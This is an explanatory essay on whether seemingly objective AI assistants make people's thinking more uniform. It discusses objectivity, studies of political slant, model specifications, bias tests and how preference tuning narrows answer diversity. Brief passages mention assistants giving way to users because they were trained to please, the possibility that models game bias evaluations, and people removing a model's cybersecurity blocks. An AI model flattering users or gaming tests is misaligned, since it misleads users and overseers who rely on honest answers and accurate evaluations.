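# AI assistants that seem objective: the risk of uniform thinking and lost agency, and the case in their favour

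## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions and drafts text in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are others. Critics fear that a few assistants, all answering in a calm and impersonal voice, make people write and think alike and leave them with less control over their own conclusions. Defenders reply that many people have never had access to cheap, consistent and fairly impartial judgement, and that providing it widely would do a great deal of good.

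Suppose a hundred people ask the same assistant whether to leave a secure job. One is a 58-year-old nurse, two years short of a full pension. Another is 24, with no dependants and an offer from a company that may not exist next year. A third supports parents abroad, a fourth has a manager who bullies her, and a fifth has wanted to restore boats since school. The assistant tells nearly all of them to save six months' expenses, have the next job in hand before resigning, list the advantages and drawbacks, and talk it over with someone they trust. None of this is bad advice, and many of them would not have thought of the savings. The dispute is over how getting the same advice affects them, individually and as a group.

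### The critics' argument

For the hundred job-holders, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. The answers are alike. People in different circumstances get much the same considerations, in much the same order.
2. The answers seem objective. The tone is level, no author with an interest in the outcome is in sight, and readers take the advice to be impartial.
3. People defer to the answers. They accept the advice because of where it came from, without judging its grounds.
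4. What people write and what they think converge. The hundred decisions, and the reasons people give for them, differ less than they would have done.
5. People lose practice and control. They weigh fewer hard choices themselves, get worse at weighing them, and have less say in what they conclude.

Many people have made this argument. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review by three researchers at the University of Southern California, covers most of it. A version appeared in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. The researchers base the argument's first step on how developers train the models and on the small number of companies that supply them, so that the same completions reach millions of people. They also describe a feedback loop in which text from current models goes into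 the training of later ones, so narrow output in one generation makes the next generation's output narrower.

Their support for the second step is less direct. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the researchers' own university, Grimmett quotes Sourati's worry that the models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". That worry is about credibility, but the second step depends on people believing that an answer comes from no particular point of view, which is one of several senses of objectivity. A person can find an answer credible and still know that it reflects a particular point of view.

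The third step has a similar gap. Sourati and colleagues describe users who go along with a model's suggestion whenever it is "good enough". Strictly, deference means accepting an answer because of its source. A nurse who thinks "it's an AI, it has no axe to grind" is deferring, but one who thinks "that'll do, I'm tired" is saving effort and might have done the same with a leaflet. The difference matters for any remedy, because a warning that the assistant has a slant might influence the first nurse but would have little effect on the second.

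The researchers' fourth step extends the argument to people who don't use assistants. Sourati told Grimmett that if the people around him all thought and spoke in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same because their way would seem more acceptable. The man who wants to restore boats may never have used an assistant, but if six colleagues have told him that nobody sensible resigns without six months' savings, his own reason, that he will be sorry at seventy if he doesn't try, starts to sound unserious. On the fifth step, Sourati says that accepting suggestions instead of composing one's own text "gradually shifts agency from the user to the model".

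The argument makes two independent claims: that people's decisions become more alike, and that people lose practice in judging for themselves. If a hundred assistants gave a hundred different answers and everybody obeyed, decisions would stay varied but people would still lose practice. If everybody read the same answer critically and found it convincing, their decisions would converge without any harm to their judgement. Evidence that people's writing has become more alike is therefore not evidence that they have stopped thinking for themselves, and a critic who makes both claims needs to support each one separately.

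### The defenders' argument

Defenders start from how people decide now:

1. Many people judge questions like these badly, or have nobody competent to ask.
2. An assistant's answer is usually better than the one they would have reached or heard, and it is more consistent, since the same case gets the same answer whoever asks and at whatever hour.
3. The assistant costs little or nothing to use.
4. Spreading it is therefore a gain, and a large one, because so many people are short of advice.

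The companies that sell assistants hold a version of this view. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* lists "Which option to choose" among the questions that people bring, and claims that helping them from exploration to action "creates value for users and for the partners who serve them". The passage states the premise plainly, but it is weak evidence about users' welfare because the partners are advertisers and the passage is part of a case for advertising.

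Four scholars with no product to sell give another reason for the second step. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model is best understood as a way to use information that other people have accumulated, as print and markets are. On their account, someone who asks for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's drafts. The same would apply to the boat restorer, who may know nobody who has left a safe job for a craft, though plenty of people have done it and written about it. Sourati and colleagues, who are among the critics, also concede that the models offer "high performance and access to expertise".

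Much of the disagreement is about consistency, but defenders and critics have different situations in mind. Defenders praise consistency because it reduces *noise*, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. If two careers advisers look at the nurse's pension papers and one tells her to go while the other tells her to stay, that is noise, and she is better off without it. Critics are thinking of the nurse and the 24-year-old, who ought to get different advice because their cases differ. An assistant that told both of them to stay would be consistent but would fail at least one of them. Whether consistency helps therefore depends largely on whether two people who type the same question have the same case, and a short question often leaves out the details needed to tell.

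### How an assistant is made, and how many people use one

Training begins with an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. To write, it picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

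At this point the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "Should I leave my job?", it might produce four more similar questions, like a page from a web forum. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They then adjust it towards answers that human or automated raters prefer, a stage called preference tuning. Farrell and colleagues put the number of people who do this rating in the tens of thousands. Both the people who wrote the training text and the raters therefore influence what the hundred job-holders read.

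Sourati and colleagues think this recipe produces sameness, because prediction favours likely continuations over unusual ones. What counts as likely depends on whose writing the model was trained on, and in their view that is mostly the writing of English-speaking and better-off people. Farrell and colleagues are less sure. They agree that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. A model may therefore be less accurate about a welder whose right to stay in the country depends on his employer than about an office worker with a mortgage. But they contrast the sociologist Max Weber, who worried that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, with John Stuart Mill, who thought that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living, and they leave open which will prove the better guide. They suggest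 that several models with different perspectives could debate one another and so make use of the diversity in human writing.

Changes to the products also bear on the first step of the critics' argument. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in its ChatGPT release notes, *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), that free users in the United States could connect their financial accounts and get answers "grounded in your finances". If the nurse and the 24-year-old did this, they would see different figures, but they might still see the same considerations in the same order, with money at the top.

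OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI's website had put weekly users at more than 900 million. On the December figures, only about one user in twelve pays, which supports the third step of the defenders' argument. These are OpenAI's own counts and include people who used ChatGPT for any purpose, so they do not show how many ask for advice on a decision. However, users now ask about a wider range of subjects. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that people first used ChatGPT mostly for writing and coding help, and that finance and health were among the subjects they took up over the past year.

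### Homogenisation, agency and disempowerment

Homogenisation is a fall in the differences between people's outputs, opinions or ways of reasoning across a group. Measuring it requires a comparison, either with the same group earlier or with a similar group that didn't use the assistant. Sourati and colleagues divide the subject into language, perspective and reasoning. In the job example, homogenised language means that the resignation letters read alike. Homogenised perspective means that everyone comes to see the matter as one of financial risk, where some would have seen a duty to their parents or a calling. Homogenised reasoning means that everyone draws up a list of advantages and drawbacks. The division helps because language can become homogenised without the other two, since people who send identical letters may have left for different reasons.

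*Cognitive diversity* is the variation within a group in perspectives, knowledge and methods of reasoning. Sourati and colleagues regard it as essential to creativity and to a group's ability to solve problems, so they count its loss as a harm. But homogenisation need not be harmful. If all hundred people had held different mistaken beliefs about what happens to a pension on resignation, and the assistant had corrected them all, they would be more alike and better off.

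Agency is a person's capacity to form judgements and aims and to act on them. Handing over a single decision does not remove that capacity, any more than taking a taxi removes the ability to drive. Advice can also increase agency. The woman with the bullying manager may learn what notice she must give and what complaint she can bring, and then do something she already wanted to do.

Disempowerment is a loss of agency. It can happen to one person, such as someone who has consulted an assistant about every hard choice for ten years and can no longer make one without it. It can also happen to people collectively, when they lose control over the institutions that govern them.

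### Quality, variety and who did the judging

Both sides often fail to distinguish the quality of one person's answer, the variety across a group, and who made the judgement. Invented figures can show the difference. Suppose fifty of the hundred people would do better to leave and fifty to stay. On their own, thirty in each half choose correctly, so sixty people decide well. Twenty leave who should have stayed, and twenty stay who should have left. If they all consult an assistant whose advice leans towards caution, all fifty who should stay do so. Of the fifty who should leave, twenty-five go and the assistant persuades the other twenty-five to stay.

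The number of good decisions has risen from sixty to seventy-five, but the decisions have become less varied. The group used to divide evenly between leaving and staying. Now three-quarters stay, and all the mistakes run in one direction. The arithmetic supports both a defender who points to the fifteen extra people who chose well and a critic who points to the twenty-five workshops, moves and second careers that never happened.

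We can't tell from the figures whether the seventy-five tested the advice against what they knew of their own lives or did as they were told. Someone who follows a good source blindly also gets good results for as long as the source stays good. Better evidence would be whether they could explain the choice in their own terms a year later, and whether they would have noticed if the advice had been wrong for them.

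### Why critics speak of a side effect

Sourati and colleagues write that the models may "inadvertently" make people's ways of thinking more alike. In the usual version of the criticism, nobody wants uniformity. The company wants answers that people like, and each user wants help with a problem and may well get it. Their thinking converges because so many people do the same reasonable thing. Paid persuasion differs because somebody intends the result. If an assistant steered the hundred people towards a recruitment agency that had bought the placement, the complaint would be the familiar one about undisclosed advertising.

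In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. Farrell and colleagues mention the standard example of carbon emissions, whose cost market prices may leave out. A carbon tax can help to include it, but that requires state action. In the job example, the person who takes the cautious advice is reassured, while other people miss an unusual venture, or an unusual reason, that they might have learned from. Estimating how large such a loss could be is a task for economic models. Externalities can also be beneficial. If the nurse decides well about her pension, her children may never have to support her.

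If the critics are right about the side effect, asking individuals to hold back will do little to reduce it. A person who gives up the assistant loses all of its help but restores only about a hundredth of the group's variety, or almost none among 1.2 billion users.

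## What objectivity is and why AI answers seem to have it

The second step in the critics' argument is that an assistant's answers seem objective. The word has several senses, and people easily assume that an answer that is objective in one sense is objective in the others. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguished eight senses and argued that none can replace the rest. Five matter most for AI assistants: truth to the facts, freedom from any one standpoint, rule-following without personal discretion, neutrality between values, and agreement reached through criticism.

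### Five senses of objectivity

The simplest standard is truth to the facts. If the nurse asks at what age her scheme pays a full pension, the scheme's rules settle the matter, whatever anyone thinks. An assistant can meet this standard, and she can check its answer against the rules. But true statements alone can mislead people. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists several ways, including omitting key facts, cherry-picking examples and framing facts so that their meaning changes. For example, an assistant could tell the nurse exactly what she would lose by resigning today but omit that her scheme lets her go part-time and lose nothing.

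Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is about objectivity as freedom from any one standpoint, meaning the position, made up of experience, values and interests, from which a person judges. For Nagel, a view is more objective the less it depends on one person's make-up and place in the world. "This room is at 15 degrees" is more objective than "this room is cold", which depends on who is in the room. Nagel valued detachment, but he thought that a fully detached description would leave out, for example, what an experience is like for the person who has it. Later writers often use his title more negatively. Stray takes it to mean that nobody can experience the world without a perspective. *The System From Nowhere*, a 2026 essay, stays closer to the book and presents Nagel as a defender of detachment who saw its limits. It also recounts how the press critic Jay Rosen used the phrase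 to criticise journalists who claim authority by denying that they have a point of view.

An assistant can partly achieve this. An answer that draws on many people's accounts of changing careers depends less on any one person's life than the opinion of the boat restorer's brother-in-law does. An assistant cannot achieve it fully, because developers chose the training text, the raters and the instructions. *The System From Nowhere* describes how such decisions build up a point of view in a model. Blending many standpoints also gives some more weight than others.

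In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term *mechanical objectivity* for rule-following that leaves nothing to personal discretion. One of their examples is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splash of a falling drop from what he glimpsed in a flash of light. He drew regular, symmetrical crowns. When he photographed splashes in the 1890s, they were lopsided, and he realised he had been tidying them up. Scientists of his time increasingly preferred procedures that kept the observer's taste out of the result.

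To explain why institutions adopt such procedures, Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and business interests were attacking its projects. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, left themselves more room for judgement. A rule protects an official with little authority because the decision seems to come from the numbers, even though someone chose what to count.

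An assistant can meet this standard in part. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says they should give the same geometry proof the same mark whether the student is named Mike or Maria. A tester can check that by changing the name. But a model picks its words partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Washington policy institute Brookings, put two political quizzes to seven chatbots and repeated every question three times. Arya, which the conservative social media company Gab designed to be right-wing, gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions. Even when an assistant is consistent, its answers still depend on the discretion of the people who wrote its rules and chose its training.

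Neutrality between values means not favouring one side's idea of what matters. A neutral assistant asked whether the wealthy should pay more tax would set out the arguments about public revenue and fairness, then those about investment and capital flight, and let the reader weigh them. Assistants can do this reasonably well for familiar disputes, but they have more trouble when nobody has named the values at stake. For example, an assistant that begins its advice on leaving a job by recommending six months' savings has already put financial security first, even though the advice doesn't sound partisan.

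Helen Longino developed the idea of objectivity as agreement reached through criticism in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She treats objectivity as a property of communities, and thinks a community is more objective if its members have recognised places to criticise one another, share standards that critics can appeal to, change their views in response to criticism, and give qualified critics equal standing.

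*AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, an essay on AI and shared standards, takes an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Euler's formula relates the vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid: V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Critics then found that the formula fails for some solids with holes. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians had to find the hidden assumption that the frame broke and add it to the theorem. The revised theorem deserves more confidence because people had attacked the original.

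An assistant can report conclusions that have survived this process, such as a well-tested medical guideline, but a private conversation cannot put the assistant's own answers through it. The user may object, but no other critic sees the exchange, and the assistant may give way because it was trained to please. Its summary can therefore read like the settled view of people who have argued a matter out, even when the model has combined statements by people who never answered one another.

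### Cues that make an answer seem objective

An even tone suggests that nobody is pushing for a conclusion. OpenAI asked for something similar in its October 2025 Spec, telling models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless quoting or citing someone. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed style rules a year later so that tone could vary with a user's language, culture and preferences, but it kept the rule on objectivity. An assistant can still present a one-sided selection of facts in an even tone.

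A single answer that combines several sources can hide their disagreements. Someone who reads five newspaper columns about early retirement can see that the columnists disagree. If an assistant merges the columns, the reader won't see this unless the assistant mentions it. Brookings cites research finding that people click on fewer links when a search gives them an AI summary, so many of them never see the separate sources.

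An assistant's answer also doesn't name the engineers and raters who shaped it, whereas the nurse can learn something about a pensions leaflet from the bank's name on it. *The System From Nowhere* describes a similar gap in news coverage of the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Headline writers reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, but left out the people who had removed the model's cybersecurity blocks and tested it on a machine with a live network connection.

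The reader also sees no one with an interest in the outcome. A recruitment agent earns a fee if the nurse moves. The assistant gains nothing either way, but the company behind it does have interests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than revenue. The company may well keep that commitment, but a user cannot tell from the answer whether it has.

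Citations attach named sources to an AI's answers, but they can mislead readers about the answers' political slant. Brookings also tested Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social. It cited the same few conservative-leaning outlets for every question, often with little relevance to the subject, yet its quiz answers came out left of centre.

### Whether people take machines to be impartial

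The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that many people carry a *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, neutral and secure than people. In an experiment that he and Jinyoung Kim published in 2019, 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine or a human agent. Those who dealt with the machine were more willing to give their credit-card details, and the difference came mainly from people who already believed strongly in the rule of thumb. However, the experiment tested trust with private data, which is different from trust in advice.

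In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same estimate, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it was an algorithm's and about 30% when they thought it was other people's. Only the stated source differed, so it must have caused the extra trust.

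Other experiments found the opposite. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a human. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective. Guessing a weight has a right answer, which favours the algorithm. Whether to leave a safe job to restore boats probably strikes most people as subjective, so they may trust a machine less on the questions that worry the critics. All these experiments predate chatbots that give reasons in fluent prose.

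In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a persuasive message that a language model had written about a policy. They varied whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody as the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the label did not significantly change that effect. If people trusted machines more because they seemed impartial, the AI label should have made the messages more persuasive.

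In the largest study of perceived slant, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had produced them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, in which both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to lean towards Democratic views. Readers considered Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

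This counts against the critics' second step. If readers automatically took a calm, authorless answer for a view from nowhere, thousands of them would not have found a party lean in it, least of all those who shared the lean. But the researchers had asked them to look for slant and had given them a second answer to compare. A person at home has only one answer and is usually thinking about the problem. Political questions also have familiar sides, which help readers notice what an answer has left out, and the hundred job-holders have no such guide.

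When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially Republican readers, and reported more satisfaction with the answers. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make answers seem neutral. But these perceptions do not establish how slanted the answers really were. Most of the topics involved value trade-offs that facts cannot settle, so the study had no correct answer to measure the models against.

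### The illusion of objectivity in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists are also at risk from these cues. Their article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describes four jobs that researchers hope to give AI: searching and summarising the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing large datasets, and judging papers and grant proposals. These uses attract researchers partly because they hope AI will remove human limits, including bias.

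Messeri and Crockett define the *illusion of objectivity* as the false belief that an AI tool either has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. The tool reflects the standpoints of its training data and its developers. Suppose a psychologist asks a model to fill in a questionnaire a thousand times in place of a thousand people. She may know that the model learnt from human opinions, and so has a standpoint, but still assume that its replies cover the range of human opinion. The opinions of people who write little online, or who write in languages that are scarce in the training text, may be missing from all thousand replies.

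The two beliefs need different corrections. Explaining who built a model and how may correct the belief that it has no standpoint, but it will do little for someone who thinks the model contains everyone's standpoint. That person needs to see whose views are absent. The boat restorer could make either mistake. He might think the assistant has no opinion about careers, or that it has already taken account of people like him.

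Messeri and Crockett based their argument on existing research in psychology and the social study of science. They did not measure how many scientists hold either belief, so their article shows how the error can arise but not how common it is. They also worry that scientists in a field may come to favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools, and that those under the illusion will be slow to notice the narrowing.

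### Objectivity as a design aim and a legal demand

OpenAI made objectivity an explicit aim in its October 2025 Model Spec, which has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, OpenAI wants its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, they should chat and respect the user's preference. On contested moral questions such as euthanasia, they should present laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, although they should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that the principle may be controversial because it leaves the assistant neutral on things that some people find morally wrong.

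In one example, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. An answer that gives only the case for adoption breaks the rule. On disputed subjects, the Spec calls for the strongest arguments on each side, with attention in proportion to their "acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures can conflict, because a popular belief may have little evidence behind it. The section gives no formula for weighing them, so whoever trains or grades the model has to decide.

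Developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models can switch off the neutral default. In another of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the correct reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. In its own products, including ChatGPT, the company has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The same model could therefore attempt a balanced answer in one app and give an opinion chosen by the developer in another, perhaps in the same tone.

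OpenAI explained in March 2026 that only an explicit instruction can override the default because, although style may adapt to hints, truthfulness and objectivity should not change without the user's knowledge. The version announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026 keeps this rule. Infobae reports that users and developers may still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on what it thinks someone wants to hear. In a new example about comparing job offers, the model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

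Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Anthropic has concentrated on measurement. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair set the same task from opposing sides, for example an argument for the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. A grading model judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and engaged, so a pair would fail if one side got a long, well-supported essay and the other got three cursory paragraphs. The scores for even-handedness were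 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

The grader was Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the company repeated the grading with other models as a check. Brookings criticises the in-house tests of both OpenAI and Anthropic as opaque, since outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed them, whether anyone has audited them or whether a model could game them. Anthropic has answered part of that complaint by releasing its prompts and method. The test also measures only symmetry, so a model could pass by being equally inaccurate on both sides, or fail because one side of a factual dispute had less evidence.

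In the United States, neutrality is also a condition of selling large language models to the federal government. Under "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires truthful answers to factual questions and an acknowledgement of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* requires nonpartisan tools, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to make such judgements visible by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. The order does not regulate what companies offer the public, though a company may prefer to maintain one model for both the government and the public.

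The order's list of ideological concepts includes unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Brookings objects that this embeds conservative values under the name of neutrality. Whether systemic racism exists, and how much, is partly a factual question, so a model that avoided the subject to satisfy the neutrality principle might break the truth-seeking one. Hall makes a more practical complaint in *AI's Political Architecture*, that the administration demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure such bias, or how to keep the demand from leading to government censorship. Until better tools exist, he writes, technology executives effectively decide the models' political leanings. Porter's account of distrusted officials fits the companies quite well, because both parties attack them and a published rule or score gives them something to cite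 besides their own judgement.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Brookings calls true neutrality in language models unattainable because training data has leanings, users' questions introduce political signals, and a moderate position is still a position. Stray agrees that "objectivity" cannot serve as a design goal, but for a more basic reason. Presenting facts requires a criterion for which ones matter and how to interpret them, and that criterion cannot be derived from the facts themselves. He notes that Google Maps shows different borders to people in different countries. OpenAI similarly concedes that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values. On this argument, a more capable model would get more facts right, but someone would still have to choose its priorities.

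Stray replies that developers can still define and measure a useful approximation. He calls it *maximum equal approval* and bases it on Wikipedia's policy of a neutral point of view. Researchers take several possible answers to a controversial question and ask people on each side whether each answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it. The best answer has equal approval on each side, at the highest rate possible. Invented figures show how the choice would work.

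| Answer | Approval on side A | Approval on side B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided essay | 80% | 20% |
| Vague summary | 30% | 30% |
| Detailed account of both views | 55% | 55% |
| Longer account with more evidence | 75% | 65% |

If approval must be exactly equal, the detailed account wins with 55% on each side, even though both sides prefer the longer account. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. By that rule the longer account wins, because even its less satisfied side approves at 65%. A developer would have to pick one of these rules. The second seems better, since it would never lead to rejecting an answer that both sides prefer because it pleases one side slightly more.

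An answer can meet this measure and still change people's opinions. Stray cites an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several models moved people of all political orientations towards voting for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. He does not count that shift as proof of bias, because good arguments ought to change minds. A developer who trained a model to have no effect on voting would get one that hid good arguments, or even lied, to keep people's votes the same.

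Refusing to answer is another possible approximation, and Brookings mentions it among the safeguards that other researchers have suggested. In Brookings' tests, Gemini consistently declined to answer the quizzes. OpenAI's Spec of October 2025 treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, because silence favours the status quo. Researchers could use equal approval to test that disagreement by asking each side whether a refusal treated its view fairly.

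Measures of slant can also disagree. In the Brookings tests, Grok's answers to one quiz had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, while another quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Surveys of readers would be somewhat less crude than quizzes but would have other problems. Stray points to the hostile media effect, in which strongly committed people see even careful, balanced reporting as biased, and suggests that the best answer on a subject such as Gaza might get only 20% approval from each side. Someone must also decide which groups count as sides and which views are too marginal to include. If campaigners learnt that their approval shaped the answers, they would have a reason to withhold it until the answers changed in their favour.

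For public controversies, these problems are a matter of degree. A developer who used such a measure would know more about a model's slant than one who relied on its tone. The method is less useful for the hundred job-holders, because nobody has organised them into camps, and a surveyor would not know whom to ask whether six months' savings belongs at the top of the list.

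## Why different AI models give similar answers

Someone who distrusts one company's priorities can put the same question to another company's assistant. A nurse might do this and find that both assistants tell her to put six months' savings first. Their agreement does little to confirm the advice if both models were likely to give it whether or not it suited her. The way developers build models makes this quite likely.

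### How training narrows a model's answers

Suppose half of the online advice about leaving a secure job recommends saving first, 30% recommends negotiating shorter hours, and 20% recommends taking a few months of unpaid leave to try something else. These proportions reflect who writes online as well as what works.

A model that learnt the proportions perfectly, and picked its answers in those proportions, would give a hundred people the same mix as the training text. Prediction therefore reproduces the unevenness of the text without necessarily adding to it. In practice, models learn rare answers less well because the text contains fewer examples of them. Developers can also set the model to favour likely words. Lowering a setting called *temperature* below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Another setting, *top-p*, removes the least likely tokens. At 0.9, the model chooses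 only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so an idea that begins with an unusual word may never appear.

Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. If most of the examples come from a few sources, the model picks up their habits. Preference tuning comes next and can narrow the answers further.

### What preference tuning does to equally good answers

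In a common form of preference tuning, developers train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly raters would score an answer. They then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, but penalise it if its answers differ too much from those it gave before tuning. Without this penalty, the assistant might produce strange text that happened to score well.

Let y be an answer, p(y) its probability before tuning, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. Tuning looks for the π that makes the average of this quantity as large as possible:

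r(y) − β · log(π(y) / p(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far tuning has moved the model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty. At the best π, the quantity must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the developers could raise the average by moving a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the standard result, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

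π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

If all three pieces of career advice earn the same reward, they keep their shares of 50, 30 and 20%. But when β is small, tuning turns small differences in reward into large changes in the shares. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, tuning multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about seven.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have a small preference of this kind, for text that seems typical. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and to believe what is easy to read. To represent this, they write the reward as true quality plus α · log p(y), where α is the strength of the preference and p(y) measures how typical the answer is. Putting that into the standard result gives:

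π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality / β)

When answers are equally good, only the power of p(y) matters. If α is twice β, that power is 3, and the career advice changes as follows.

| Advice | Share before tuning | Share cubed | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save first | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| Negotiate shorter hours | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Try unpaid leave | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The last column divides each cube by the sum of the cubes, 0.160. The chance that two people get the same advice rises from 38% to 64%, even though the raters considered all three answers equally good and had only a slight preference for familiar answers.

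Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this taste, using a dataset in which people had scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under an untuned model, and the estimates of α were 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another. However, raters may have preferred those answers for another reason, such as clarity. The power for any real assistant also can't be calculated from these estimates, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, and β differs between developers.

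### Which stage of training loses the most variety

Researchers usually measure variety with an *embedding model*, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts get a similarity score near 1 if their lists are almost the same, and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity.

Zhang and colleagues measured variety this way in poems by Tülu 3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The untuned model scored 45.4%, falling to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 10.8% after preference tuning. Each tuning stage roughly halved the variety, so raters' taste for typical text can explain only part of the loss.

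The choice of fine-tuning examples strongly affects how much variety a model loses at that stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares small versions of another open model, Olmo 3. Its developers fine-tuned one version on step-by-step solutions written by only two other models. Averaged over 15 tasks, that version lost 62% of its original variety in fine-tuning and another 4% in preference tuning. A version fine-tuned on examples from more sources lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in preference tuning. Both ended with little more than a third of their original variety. Versions that skipped both stages and were trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, kept 93%.

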